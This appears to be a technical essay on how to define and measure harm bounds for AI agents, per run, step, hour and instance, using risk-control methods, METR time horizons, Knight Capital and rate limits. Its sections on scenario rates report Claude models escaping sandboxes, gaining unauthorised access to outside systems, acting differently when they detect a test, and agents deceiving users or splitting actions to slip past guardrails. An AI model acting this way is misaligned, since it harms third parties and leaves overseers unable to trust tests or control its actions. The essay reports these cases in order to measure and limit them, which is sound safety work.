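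The system accepts the run if this score is at most a threshold λ. Otherwise it declines to answer, searches again or asks a human. To choose λ, the developer collects past runs and has people or automatic checks label each step. A run counts as a failure if any of its steps failed. The developer then sets λ the way CORA sets its threshold, but counts failed runs instead of harmful actions. The chance that the system accepts a failed run is then at most the chosen target. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method treats the whole run as a single data point and only requires the runs to be exchangeable. This requirement is weaker than CORA's, but it fails if users start asking for different things or if one run leaves notes that the next one reads.

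Opoku and Banahene also prove that controlling the risk of the final answer does not control the risk of the run. For accepted runs,

P(any failure) = P(wrong final answer) + P(right final answer, but an earlier step failed)

where each term is a share of all runs. Suppose a system accepts 800 of 1,000 runs. Ten of these end in a wrong answer, and in 40 others the agent answers correctly but sends a customer's records to the wrong tool along the way. A check on final answers finds a risk of 1%, but the true figure for whole runs is 5%. A stricter check on final answers need not help, since nothing in the answers may reveal the other 40 failures.

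The most realistic of the paper's experiments used an agent that searched passages from SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, and sometimes called a counting tool. The target was to accept failed runs in at most 8% of cases. Halfway through, the experimenters made the tasks harder by adding irrelevant passages and more work for the tool. After the change, a threshold calibrated on final answers accepted failed runs in 35.5% of cases, and a fixed threshold calibrated on whole runs did so in 22.9%. The full method, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one, reduced this to 5.5%. In the paper's other experiments, the fixed threshold on whole runs was enough to meet the target.

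The full method achieved this by intervening in 86.4% of the harder tasks. The paper defines risk as a share of all runs, so if 5.5% of runs were accepted failures and the system accepted only 13.6% of runs, about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. CORA's rate per proposed action has the same problem. The agent made no calls to a commercial language model. Its failures were mostly poor searches and unsupported answers, which may or may not harm anyone.

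ToolChain-CRC can also raise an alarm partway through a run, which addresses the objection that a verdict on a whole run comes too late. Its guarantee limits how often the alarm stops acceptable runs, but doesn't limit how often the alarm misses dangerous ones.

### A two-step example

Developers often have separate guarantees for the parts of a system and need one for the whole. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied this problem for agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. If the two steps fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail on the same run with probability q, then

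P(at least one step fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q

The union bound leaves out q. The table shows how much this matters when each step fails 5% of the time.

| How the failures relate | Both steps fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same run | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Correlation of 0.298 | 1.67% | 8.33% |
| Always on the same run | 5% | 5% |

The average correlation between failures in Li's experiments was 0.298. A correlation of this size lowers the chance that a run fails, because more of the failures fall on the same runs, but the expected number of failed steps remains 0.1. When harm requires both parts to fail, as with an agent and the guardrail that checks it, the same correlation makes harm 6.7 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

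Li tested six open models on two sets of network traffic, allowing each step a 5% chance of failure. A step failed if its set of plausible labels left out the correct one. On average 7.3% of runs failed, within the union bound of 10%. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset slightly exceeded that bound, at 10.6%. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibrations and doesn't cover each calibrated system.

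The correlation was close to zero on one dataset and averaged 0.58 on the other. It stayed about the same when different models handled the two steps, and disappeared when Li shuffled the samples so that the steps no longer dealt with the same traffic. Some inputs were apparently hard for every model, so using a different model for each step would not have made the failures independent. In an earlier version of the experiment, the correlation was 0.78, but only because the second step's labels were the first step's labels renamed, so the pipeline counted one mistake as two.

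With more than two steps, correcting for overlap can give a figure that is too low. Suppose three steps each fail on the same 5% of runs. The union bound gives 15%. Subtracting the overlap for all three pairs of steps gives 0%, although the true figure is 5%. Li proves that it is safe to subtract the overlaps along a chain, here between steps one and two and between steps two and three, which gives the correct 5%. But pairwise overlaps don't generally determine the chance that a run fails. In another of Li's examples, three steps each fail half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, yet the chance that a run fails could be 73% or 96%.

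Counting failed runs directly is therefore usually better if one organisation can observe all the steps. In Li's experiments, a direct count gave an average upper limit of 8.6%, compared with 9.9% for one built from separate measurements of each step. But the direct count needed a large sample, and with about a tenth as many runs it gave 12.4%, which is worse than the union bound.

### Dividing an allowance among steps

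*CENTRY* works in the opposite direction, dividing a total allowance for the next T steps equally among them. Li's experiments give some support for equal shares. With a total allowance of 5%, an equal split led to failures in 3.3% of runs, compared with 3.9% and 4.1% when one step received 70% of the allowance. At 10%, the equal split was no better than giving the first step more.

CENTRY's allowance limits the chance that an estimated source of risk, such as the model or its training data, exceeds a budget at any of the T steps. It does not directly limit harm. Because the budgets permit some risk, a system could stay within all of them and still cause harm. An operator who wants a harm bound for an episode has to add to this allowance the harm that can occur while all the budgets hold.

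The number of steps is also hard to know in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If a developer divides the task's allowance by 20 and the agent takes 80 steps, the task uses four times its allowance. To prevent this, the developer must either stop the agent at step 20 or divide by the largest number of steps it may take.

### Rates per scenario in current evaluations

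AI developers often report risk per scenario, meaning a test episode that gives a model a particular opportunity to misbehave, such as escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment it is supposed to stay inside). Anthropic reported fewer such escapes in controlled tests of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

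A rate from such a test does not apply directly to ordinary tasks. It resembles a failure probability per demand, since it measures what the model does when it has an opportunity. To estimate a rate in deployment, an operator also needs to know how often opportunities arise. Suppose a model escapes in 3% of test scenarios, one real task in 1,000 offers an opportunity, and the model behaves as it did in the test. The rate is then 3 × 10⁻⁵ per task, or about six cases an hour in the example fleet of 200,000 tasks an hour. If only one task in a million offers an opportunity, the fleet has about one case a week. Not every case would do damage, so the harm rate could be lower.

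The model may also behave differently outside a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during a separate behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked signs that the model was treating the situation as a test to a substantive choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model safer or less safe, so it's unclear whether to adjust the rates from its tests up or down.

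In an evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21% per episode, but it comes from one unusually tempting task.

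A rate can change greatly depending on which episodes are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found the fourth separately, then searched a far larger collection and found no others of similar severity.

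| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 tests with suspected internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for closer review | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| About 481 million of all kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first, although the models are no safer. The large collection includes many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, in which this kind of incident was unlikely or impossible. It also includes logs from subagents, which handle part of another agent's work, so some transcripts cover only part of an episode. The first rate is the most useful for someone about to run similar tests with internet access, but none of them is a rate for ordinary customers.

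Other figures use a smaller unit. Anthropic found certain kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. If a completion is a single response and a task takes 50 of them, up to 0.5% of tasks could include such behaviour. Comparing this with the 21% in the UK test cannot show which model is safer, because the two numbers measure different behaviour in different situations.

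### Being right once and being right every time

A task can require many correct steps, so accuracy on a single attempt can overstate how reliably a model completes it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. If they tried each of the four variants in a group four times, they would get all 16 answers right an estimated 85.8% of the time on average.

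If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions, much as failures clustered on difficult traffic in one of Li's datasets. An operator who assumed independence would be too pessimistic about a typical task. But clustering also means that a model may fail almost every time on a particular kind of task, and a customer who often needs that kind will see a failure rate far above the average.

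These percentages do not estimate harm in deployment. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, which raises the error rate. They also used single questions without tools, so the models could not build on an earlier mistake or notice and correct it. The harm from an error also depends on the task, since miscounting coffee mugs is harmless in itself but an agent that miscounts pills could injure someone.

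### Short tasks and long tasks

A task may take seconds or days, but the same per-task limit applies to both. If the limit is 10⁻⁴ per task, an instance that does ten-second tasks around the clock completes 360 an hour and could cause harm about once every 28 hours. An instance that does three-day tasks could cause harm only once every 82 years. The limit is therefore about 26,000 times as strict per hour for the long tasks, whether or not their risk grows in proportion to their length.

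The formula in ToolChain-CRC has a similar effect. If every step has a risk score of 0.01, a run of five steps scores 4.9% and a run of 50 steps scores 39.5%. With λ at 10%, the system accepts the short run and stops the long one. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate probabilities. But if 0.01 is the lowest score the checker can give, the system will reject long tasks however safe they are.

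Operators can set different limits for different classes of task, such as 10⁻⁷ for looking up an address and 10⁻⁴ for migrating a database. They should assign the class before the task begins, based on the request and the permissions it needs. If they classified tasks by how long they took, an agent that struggled and kept trying would move into a class with a more generous limit. Wang and colleagues argue that no single count defines a long task. In their example of the renamed account, the task took many turns but involved only two external changes, so classifying tasks by what the agent is allowed to change may predict harm better than classifying them by length.

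Classes also make the permitted total depend on the mix of work. The limits above allow 0.1 harmful events a day from a million address lookups and another 0.1 from 1,000 database migrations. If customers start requesting ten times as many migrations, the permitted total rises from 0.2 to 1.1 a day, even though the limits haven't changed.

### Splitting work to gain allowance

A company that asks an agent to pay 100 invoices could call this one task or 100 tasks. With a bound of 10⁻⁴ per task, the total allowance is 10⁻⁴ in the first case and up to 10⁻² in the second. Agents can split actions to pass a guardrail, whereas the operator can raise its allowance here just by changing how it records tasks. It may do this unintentionally, for instance by adopting software that passes each invoice to a separate subagent.

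One remedy is to give the allowance to the customer's original request and make all subtasks share it. An agent with an allowance of 10⁻⁴ could give each of 100 subagents 10⁻⁶, or give more to those with riskier work. The shares must total no more than the original allowance, and a subagent that starts others must give them part of its own share. Customers can still split their own requests, but a customer who sends 100 requests at least knows that the risk applies 100 times.

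### Agents that never stop

An agent that monitors a company's inbox for months has no natural end to its episode. If its hazard rate stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the probability that it eventually causes harm approaches 1, so no useful limit on that probability can hold for an endless episode. CENTRY has a separate result for endless operation, which limits the chance that the risk ratings are far over budget at any given late moment, but not the chance that they are ever far over budget.

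Fixed-length windows solve part of this problem. An operator might allow a risk of 10⁻³ per day and have a guardrail keep a running total that resets at midnight. The agent could then use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, taking on twice the daily risk within minutes. A rolling window, which always covers the most recent 24 hours, prevents this. CENTRY also uses a rolling window, but at every step it covers the next T steps.

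When each window has its own limit, the bound for the whole deployment grows with the number of windows. A million steps contain 1,000 separate windows of 1,000 steps. If each has an allowance of 10⁻³, the union bound for the deployment reaches 1. Keeping the total to 10⁻³ requires an allowance of 10⁻⁶ per window. A harmful sequence can also span two windows. DreamGuard's example agent might move the confidential file on Monday and create the public link on Friday, so a guardrail should keep a record of earlier actions even after it resets the allowance.

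### Forced resets

Operators can instead end the episode themselves by regularly stopping the agent and clearing its working memory, which may remove a false belief before the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, following a fixed protocol. Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before a visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against the error before the failure, but they seldom acted on it.

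However, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A full reset that discards the plan might do better, but the study didn't test one. It also sampled only failed runs, mostly attempts to answer research questions, so it can't show how often resets would prevent harm.

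Resets can create new risks. An agent that forgets what it has done may do it again, and Wang and colleagues note that agents restored from a saved state can repeat payments. The operator therefore needs a record of completed payments and other irreversible actions that survives the reset. Resets also create more episodes, so if the limit is per episode, restarting an agent every hour instead of every day gives it 24 times the allowance. The operator should reduce the limit to match.

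### Harm after the episode ends

A reset does not undo anything outside the agent. The renamed account keeps its new name, and an outsider may find the public link weeks after the agent has stopped. If evaluators record only the harm visible at the end, a model that leaves dangerous files behind can look safer than one that causes immediate but minor damage.

An operator could keep each episode's record open for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and count any harm from the episode that appears in that time. The right period depends on how quickly the harm becomes apparent. A mistaken payment usually shows up on the next bank statement, whereas a software flaw may go unnoticed for years. With a longer period, the operator counts more of the harm but waits longer for the result, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

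Two episodes can cause a harm together. One may save a false payment instruction in the agent's long-term memory, and another may follow it a month later. Neither would have caused harm alone, so a limit per episode requires a rule for which one to count. A limit on the whole deployment over a year covers the harm whichever episode is counted.

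## Bounds per hour at machine speed

Many safety standards set limits per hour because a yearly limit is hard to act on while an agent is running. People near a machine are at risk for as long as they stay there, however many commands its controller sends. A patient on an infusion pump, for example, cares about the chance of an overdose during the day, not how often the software adjusts the flow.

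Overseers also need time to respond. Suppose they take ten minutes to notice that an agent is doing damage and shut it down. In that time, an agent that performs 1,000 actions an hour performs about 170, and one that performs 1,000 actions a second performs 600,000. Both agents could meet the same limit on harm per action, but staff might be able to reverse 170 actions by hand and could never reverse 600,000.

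### Clock time, instance-hours and human time

"Per hour" is ambiguous for an AI agent. Suppose a database migration would take an engineer 40 hours, and four instances working in parallel finish it in two. The job takes two hours of clock time and eight instance-hours, and the engineer's 40 hours are its human-equivalent hours. A limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour therefore allows the job a total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 8 × 10⁻⁴ or 4 × 10⁻³, depending on which hour it refers to.

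Clock time suits bystanders and overseers because it is the time they experience. Instance-hours are easy for an operator to log, but they include time when an instance is waiting for a reply and can do no harm. An operator could halve its harm rate per instance-hour by running one idle instance for every active one.

Human-equivalent hours allow a comparison between an agent and the people who used to do the work. If a bookkeeper makes one serious error per 1,000 hours, an agent that makes as many serious errors in the same amount of work but finishes it ten times as fast has the same error rate per human-equivalent hour and ten times the rate per clock hour.

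The best-known measure of human-equivalent time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

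An hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed level of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A harm bound per human-equivalent hour would be subject to the same uncertainty.

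A harm bound would also have to count hours differently from METR, which doesn't consider 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems a 1,000-hour task because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Each problem is another opportunity for harm, so a measure of exposure has to add up all 1,000 hours. Some work, such as adjusting a motor 1,000 times a second, has no human completion time to count because no person could do it.

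### When an agent gets faster

An instance in the example fleet takes 1,000 actions an hour, so a limit of 10⁻³ per instance-hour is equivalent to an average of 10⁻⁶ per action. If the instance speeds up, the two limits are no longer equivalent.

| Actions per hour | Allowance per action with a fixed 10⁻³ per hour | Expected harmful events per hour with a fixed 10⁻⁶ per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
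| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |
| 3.6 million (1,000 a second) | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 |

If the agent becomes ten times faster, an hourly limit allows a tenth as much harm per action, so the developer has to make each action ten times safer to stay compliant. Under a per-action limit, the developer can leave the model as it is, and the people around it face ten times as much harm per hour.

Which outcome is fairer depends on how the operator uses the extra speed. If an agent finishes its usual eight hours of work in 48 minutes and then stops, the public faces the same number of actions each day as before. A limit per instance-hour would cut the day's allowance by 90%, while a limit per day of clock time would leave it unchanged. If the operator instead fills the eight hours with ten times as much work, the daily limit keeps the total risk the same. A limit per action or per human-equivalent hour lets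 the risk grow with the amount of work. That may be acceptable if the customers who benefit also bear the risk, but not if bystanders bear it.

An agent can work faster without taking more actions per hour. METR attributes much of its agents' speed to their taking fewer actions than people do, for instance by writing a program in one go. Such an agent may finish a job in a tenth of the time with a tenth of the actions, so a per-action limit allows less total harm per job.

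When an AI acts very fast, tiny probabilities per action add up quickly. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives the example of an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second, each with a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure. On average it would fail once every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. Aviation also uses a limit of one in a billion, but per flight hour. The AI in Yao's example has a failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, 3.6 million times the aviation limit. To meet 10⁻⁹ per hour, each decision could have a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

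These figures are averages, and the failures may not be evenly spaced. A controller that reads a sensor 1,000 times a second makes almost the same decision each time. If a misleading reading lasts one second and causes 1,000 failures, the same average of about 31 failures a year means one burst about every 32 years. An hourly limit for such a controller should specify whether a burst counts as one event or 1,000.

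### The half-life hypothesis

A single hourly rate is most useful if the hazard rate is constant, because the chance of harm in an hour is then the same however long the agent has been running. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that something like this holds for failures in METR's tasks. An agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time has a half-life T, and

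P(success on a task that takes a person time t) = 2^(−t/T)

The half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them is enough to fail the task.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for greater reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

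The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where the model predicts only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the prediction for six hours.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different abilities.

Horizons have since grown much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the hazard is constant, a half-life of 40 human-hours would imply a hazard of about 1.7% per human-hour.

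### Apparently falling hazards

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was at one hour.

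The value of k affects how long an agent should run. Suppose failures are rare and an operator can do ten hours of work in one run or in ten one-hour runs. If k is 0.6 within each run, splitting the work causes about 2.5 times as many failures, because each new run begins in the early period, when the failure rate is highest. If k is 2, splitting the work cuts failures to a tenth.

Whether the hazard is constant matters even more at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard implies that the agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of up to 35 minutes. With a Weibull shape parameter k of 0.6, the 99% horizon is two minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times longer. METR says that it cannot estimate 99% horizons without a much larger and cleaner set of tests, with about 300 highly diverse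 tasks in each range of lengths. Harm bounds usually require reliability far above 99%, where all these curves are least trustworthy.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show that the hazard falls during a task. METR's data come from different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per human-hour, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1. In the table, the apparent hazard is the rate at which average success falls as tasks get longer, divided by average success.

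| Task length in human-hours | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 63.6% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 81.9% | 47.7% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 34.4% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 44.9% | 22.5% | 0.10 |

The hazard is constant within every task, but an analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that it falls from 0.55 for the shortest tasks to 0.10 at eight hours. This is because the agent fails almost all the hard tasks at longer lengths, so nearly all its successes there are on easy ones.

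Statisticians call a hidden difference like this frailty, by analogy with people who look equally healthy but are not equally likely to die. Ord had already raised the possibility in a footnote to a 2025 paper. METR's results suggest that the differences between tasks are large. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

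Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the curve across tasks has a k of 0.6, the k within each task can be anything from 0.6 upwards. The proof assumes that the hazard has the same shape in every task and that tasks differ only by a constant factor, whose distribution doesn't depend on task length. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task, and rules out only a hazard that falls faster than the curve suggests.

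Repeating each task provides more information. In the example, two independent runs of the same two-hour task both succeed in 34.4% of cases, averaged over easy and hard tasks. This equals the success rate of a single run on four-hour tasks, because under a constant hazard two two-hour runs carry as much risk as one four-hour run. If the hazard rose within each task, the rate at which both runs succeed would equal the success rate of a single run on tasks shorter than four hours, or longer than four hours if the hazard fell.

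Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls. For some of the best models, the results suggested that it rises. In the older of METR's two data releases, all five leading models showed signs of a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches, which reduces the risk that a shared technical problem affected both runs. In the newer release, three of the five leading models for which this comparison was possible showed the same signs. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed signs of a rising hazard.

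### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao's method assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task, which the paper calls the prefix assumption. METR's data cannot confirm this, because they record only whether the agent completed each task and include no task at two lengths. Zhao proved that whenever an agent's chance of success falls with task length, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption reproduces those success rates, even if the assumption is false.

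Zhao therefore ran four experiments, with the main analyses preregistered, using problems in two lengths that shared the same opening steps. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step it had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. A 24-step problem matched the first half of a 48-step problem except for the length of the lists and the number of answers requested. Each experiment had 100 problems, and the model attempted each version eight times.

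In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 when it continued to step 48. That is a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In the other tests of this model, the drop was between 9.5 and 14 points. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the problem continued to step 96. The longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause, accounting for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

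The prefix assumption was therefore false for these problems. A task's length can make it harder from the start, and data like METR's cannot separate this effect from a hazard that rises as the agent works.

The experiments also recorded where in each run the first error occurred, so Zhao could examine the hazard within a run. With a constant hazard, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that. Errors were much more common in the second half, at least on some problems. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and presented the second half as a new problem, the error rate returned to that of a short problem.

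This is some evidence for splitting long work into shorter runs, provided someone can verify the intermediate result. But it comes from two small models doing arithmetic without tools. An agent that debugs software can test its work and recover from errors, which might make its hazard fall.

An hourly average remains valid when the hazard changes during a run, as long as the mix of run lengths stays the same. If the hazard rises as a run goes on and customers start requesting longer runs, the average rises. Operators can check whether the hazard rises by recording how long an agent had been running when each harmful event occurred.

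### Failed tasks and harmful actions

All these data measure task failure, not harm. An agent that gives up on a programming problem has failed in METR's sense but may have done no damage, while an agent that completes its task can still leak a password along the way. A half-life of 40 human-hours therefore doesn't imply a 50% chance that the agent will cause harm in 40 hours.

Converting a failure hazard into a rate of harm would require knowing how often failures cause harm and how often successful runs do. If one failure in 1,000 were harmful and successful runs never were, a failure hazard of 1.7% per human-hour would correspond to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per human-hour. Nobody has measured either rate for general-purpose agents, and both would depend on the agent's permissions.

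METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. Calculating an hourly rate from this list would also require knowing how many hours agents ran without incident and how many incidents went unreported. Unlike a failed task, a harmful action need not end the run, so an agent may cause harm repeatedly in one hour.

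### Failures that depend on inputs

A more basic objection is that time doesn't cause a learned model to fail. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, argued this in 2026. It said that a learned model's failures are mostly systematic and recur with particular inputs, so a failure rate per hour "does not tell us where the model will break".

As with failure probabilities per demand, the reply is that failures occur as often as the inputs that trigger them. If the mix of inputs is stable,

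failures per hour = inputs per hour × share of inputs on which the model fails

An agent that handles 600 requests an hour and fails on one in a million has a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The reply holds only if conditions are stable. If requests of the troublesome kind become 50 times as common at the end of the tax year, the rate rises to 0.03 per hour although the model hasn't changed. An average can also hide a regular pattern. An agent that always fails on a report that arrives at two o'clock every morning, and never fails otherwise, averages 0.04 failures per hour, but an overseer who knew the pattern could be present at two.

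An hourly bound is therefore still possible, but the operator has to keep checking that the mix of inputs still matches the one the bound is based on. To find the inputs that cause failures, developers need tests organised by type of input.

### Harm that outran its overseers

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, showed in 2012 how much damage an automated system can do before people stop it. The system was conventional trading software with no learned model, but it acted at a speed that AI agents may soon reach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

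Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old, defective function. When trading opened on 1 August, new orders activated that function, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and so kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

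People had several chances to intervene. In about the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw large positions building at the opening, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic warnings, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the defective function on those as well.

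The number of failures depends on the unit. Knight had one failure that day, or 212 if the unit is a customer order, or more than four million if it is a trade. The trades came at about 1,500 a second and lost about $115 each on average, so a guardrail that checked each trade for a serious loss would probably have let nearly all of them through, even though Knight was losing about $10 million a minute.

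An automatic limit on the total position could have stopped the losses almost immediately. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

US rules already required brokers to use more than one unit. Brokers had to block orders of abnormal price or size "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", and orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset financial limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under these rules, which the SEC had adopted in 2010 (SEC 2013).

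### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions of a certain kind an agent may take in a given period. It converts a bound per action into one per hour. If software allows at most N consequential actions an hour and each has a probability of harm of at most p, then

expected harmful actions per hour ≤ N × p

If an agent is capped at 100 payments an hour and the limit is 10⁻⁶ per payment, the expected number of harmful payments is at most 10⁻⁴ per hour, however fast the agent could work. In Yao's example, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per decision, a cap of 100 decisions an hour would mean about one failure every 1,100 years instead of one every 11.6 days.

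The cap only needs to cover actions that can do harm. An agent can read thousands of files an hour and still have to wait before its next payment. Slower action also leaves more time for checks. Aerospace America points out that a safety monitor has to finish its check before the system acts, so a decision due in milliseconds gets a simpler check than one due in seconds. At 100 payments an hour, a guardrail has an average of 36 seconds to check each one.

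Rate limits also contain the damage when the estimate of p is wrong. If a fault makes every payment harmful and staff take half an hour to stop the agent, a cap of 100 payments an hour limits the damage to 50 payments, while a cap of 10,000 an hour would allow 5,000. The cap limits the number of harmful payments whatever their probability, as long as it works and staff respond in time.

As with the union bound, p has to hold for every action, not just on average. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments an hour with an average risk of 10⁻⁶, but all the risk is in 100 urgent payments, each with a 10⁻⁴ probability of harm. If the agent sends the urgent payments first, a cap of 100 an hour lets all of them through. The expected harm is then 10⁻² per hour, the same as without a cap and 100 times the result of using the average risk as p in the formula.

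One batch payment to 1,000 suppliers might count as a single action, so a cap on the number of payments must be paired with a cap on the total amount paid. Commands that prevent harm, such as stopping a machine or cancelling a transfer, should be exempt from the cap. A motor controller that must act 1,000 times a second can't wait, so its developer has to make each action safer or limit what the motor can physically do.

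A cap limits harm only across the actions it covers. If an operator gives each of 10,000 instances its own cap of 100 payments an hour, the fleet can still make a million payments an hour.

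## Many instances running at once

A limit of 10⁻⁶ harmful events per instance-hour looks strict to someone running a single agent, which would cause harm only about once in 114 years of continuous operation. At the same rate, 10,000 instances would together cause harm about once every 100 hours, and a million instances about once an hour.

### How quickly a fleet can grow

Published figures usually count users or computing capacity, not running instances. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in a year according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. If the number of instances grew at the same rate as capacity and each caused harm at a constant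 rate, total harm would double about every five and a half months.

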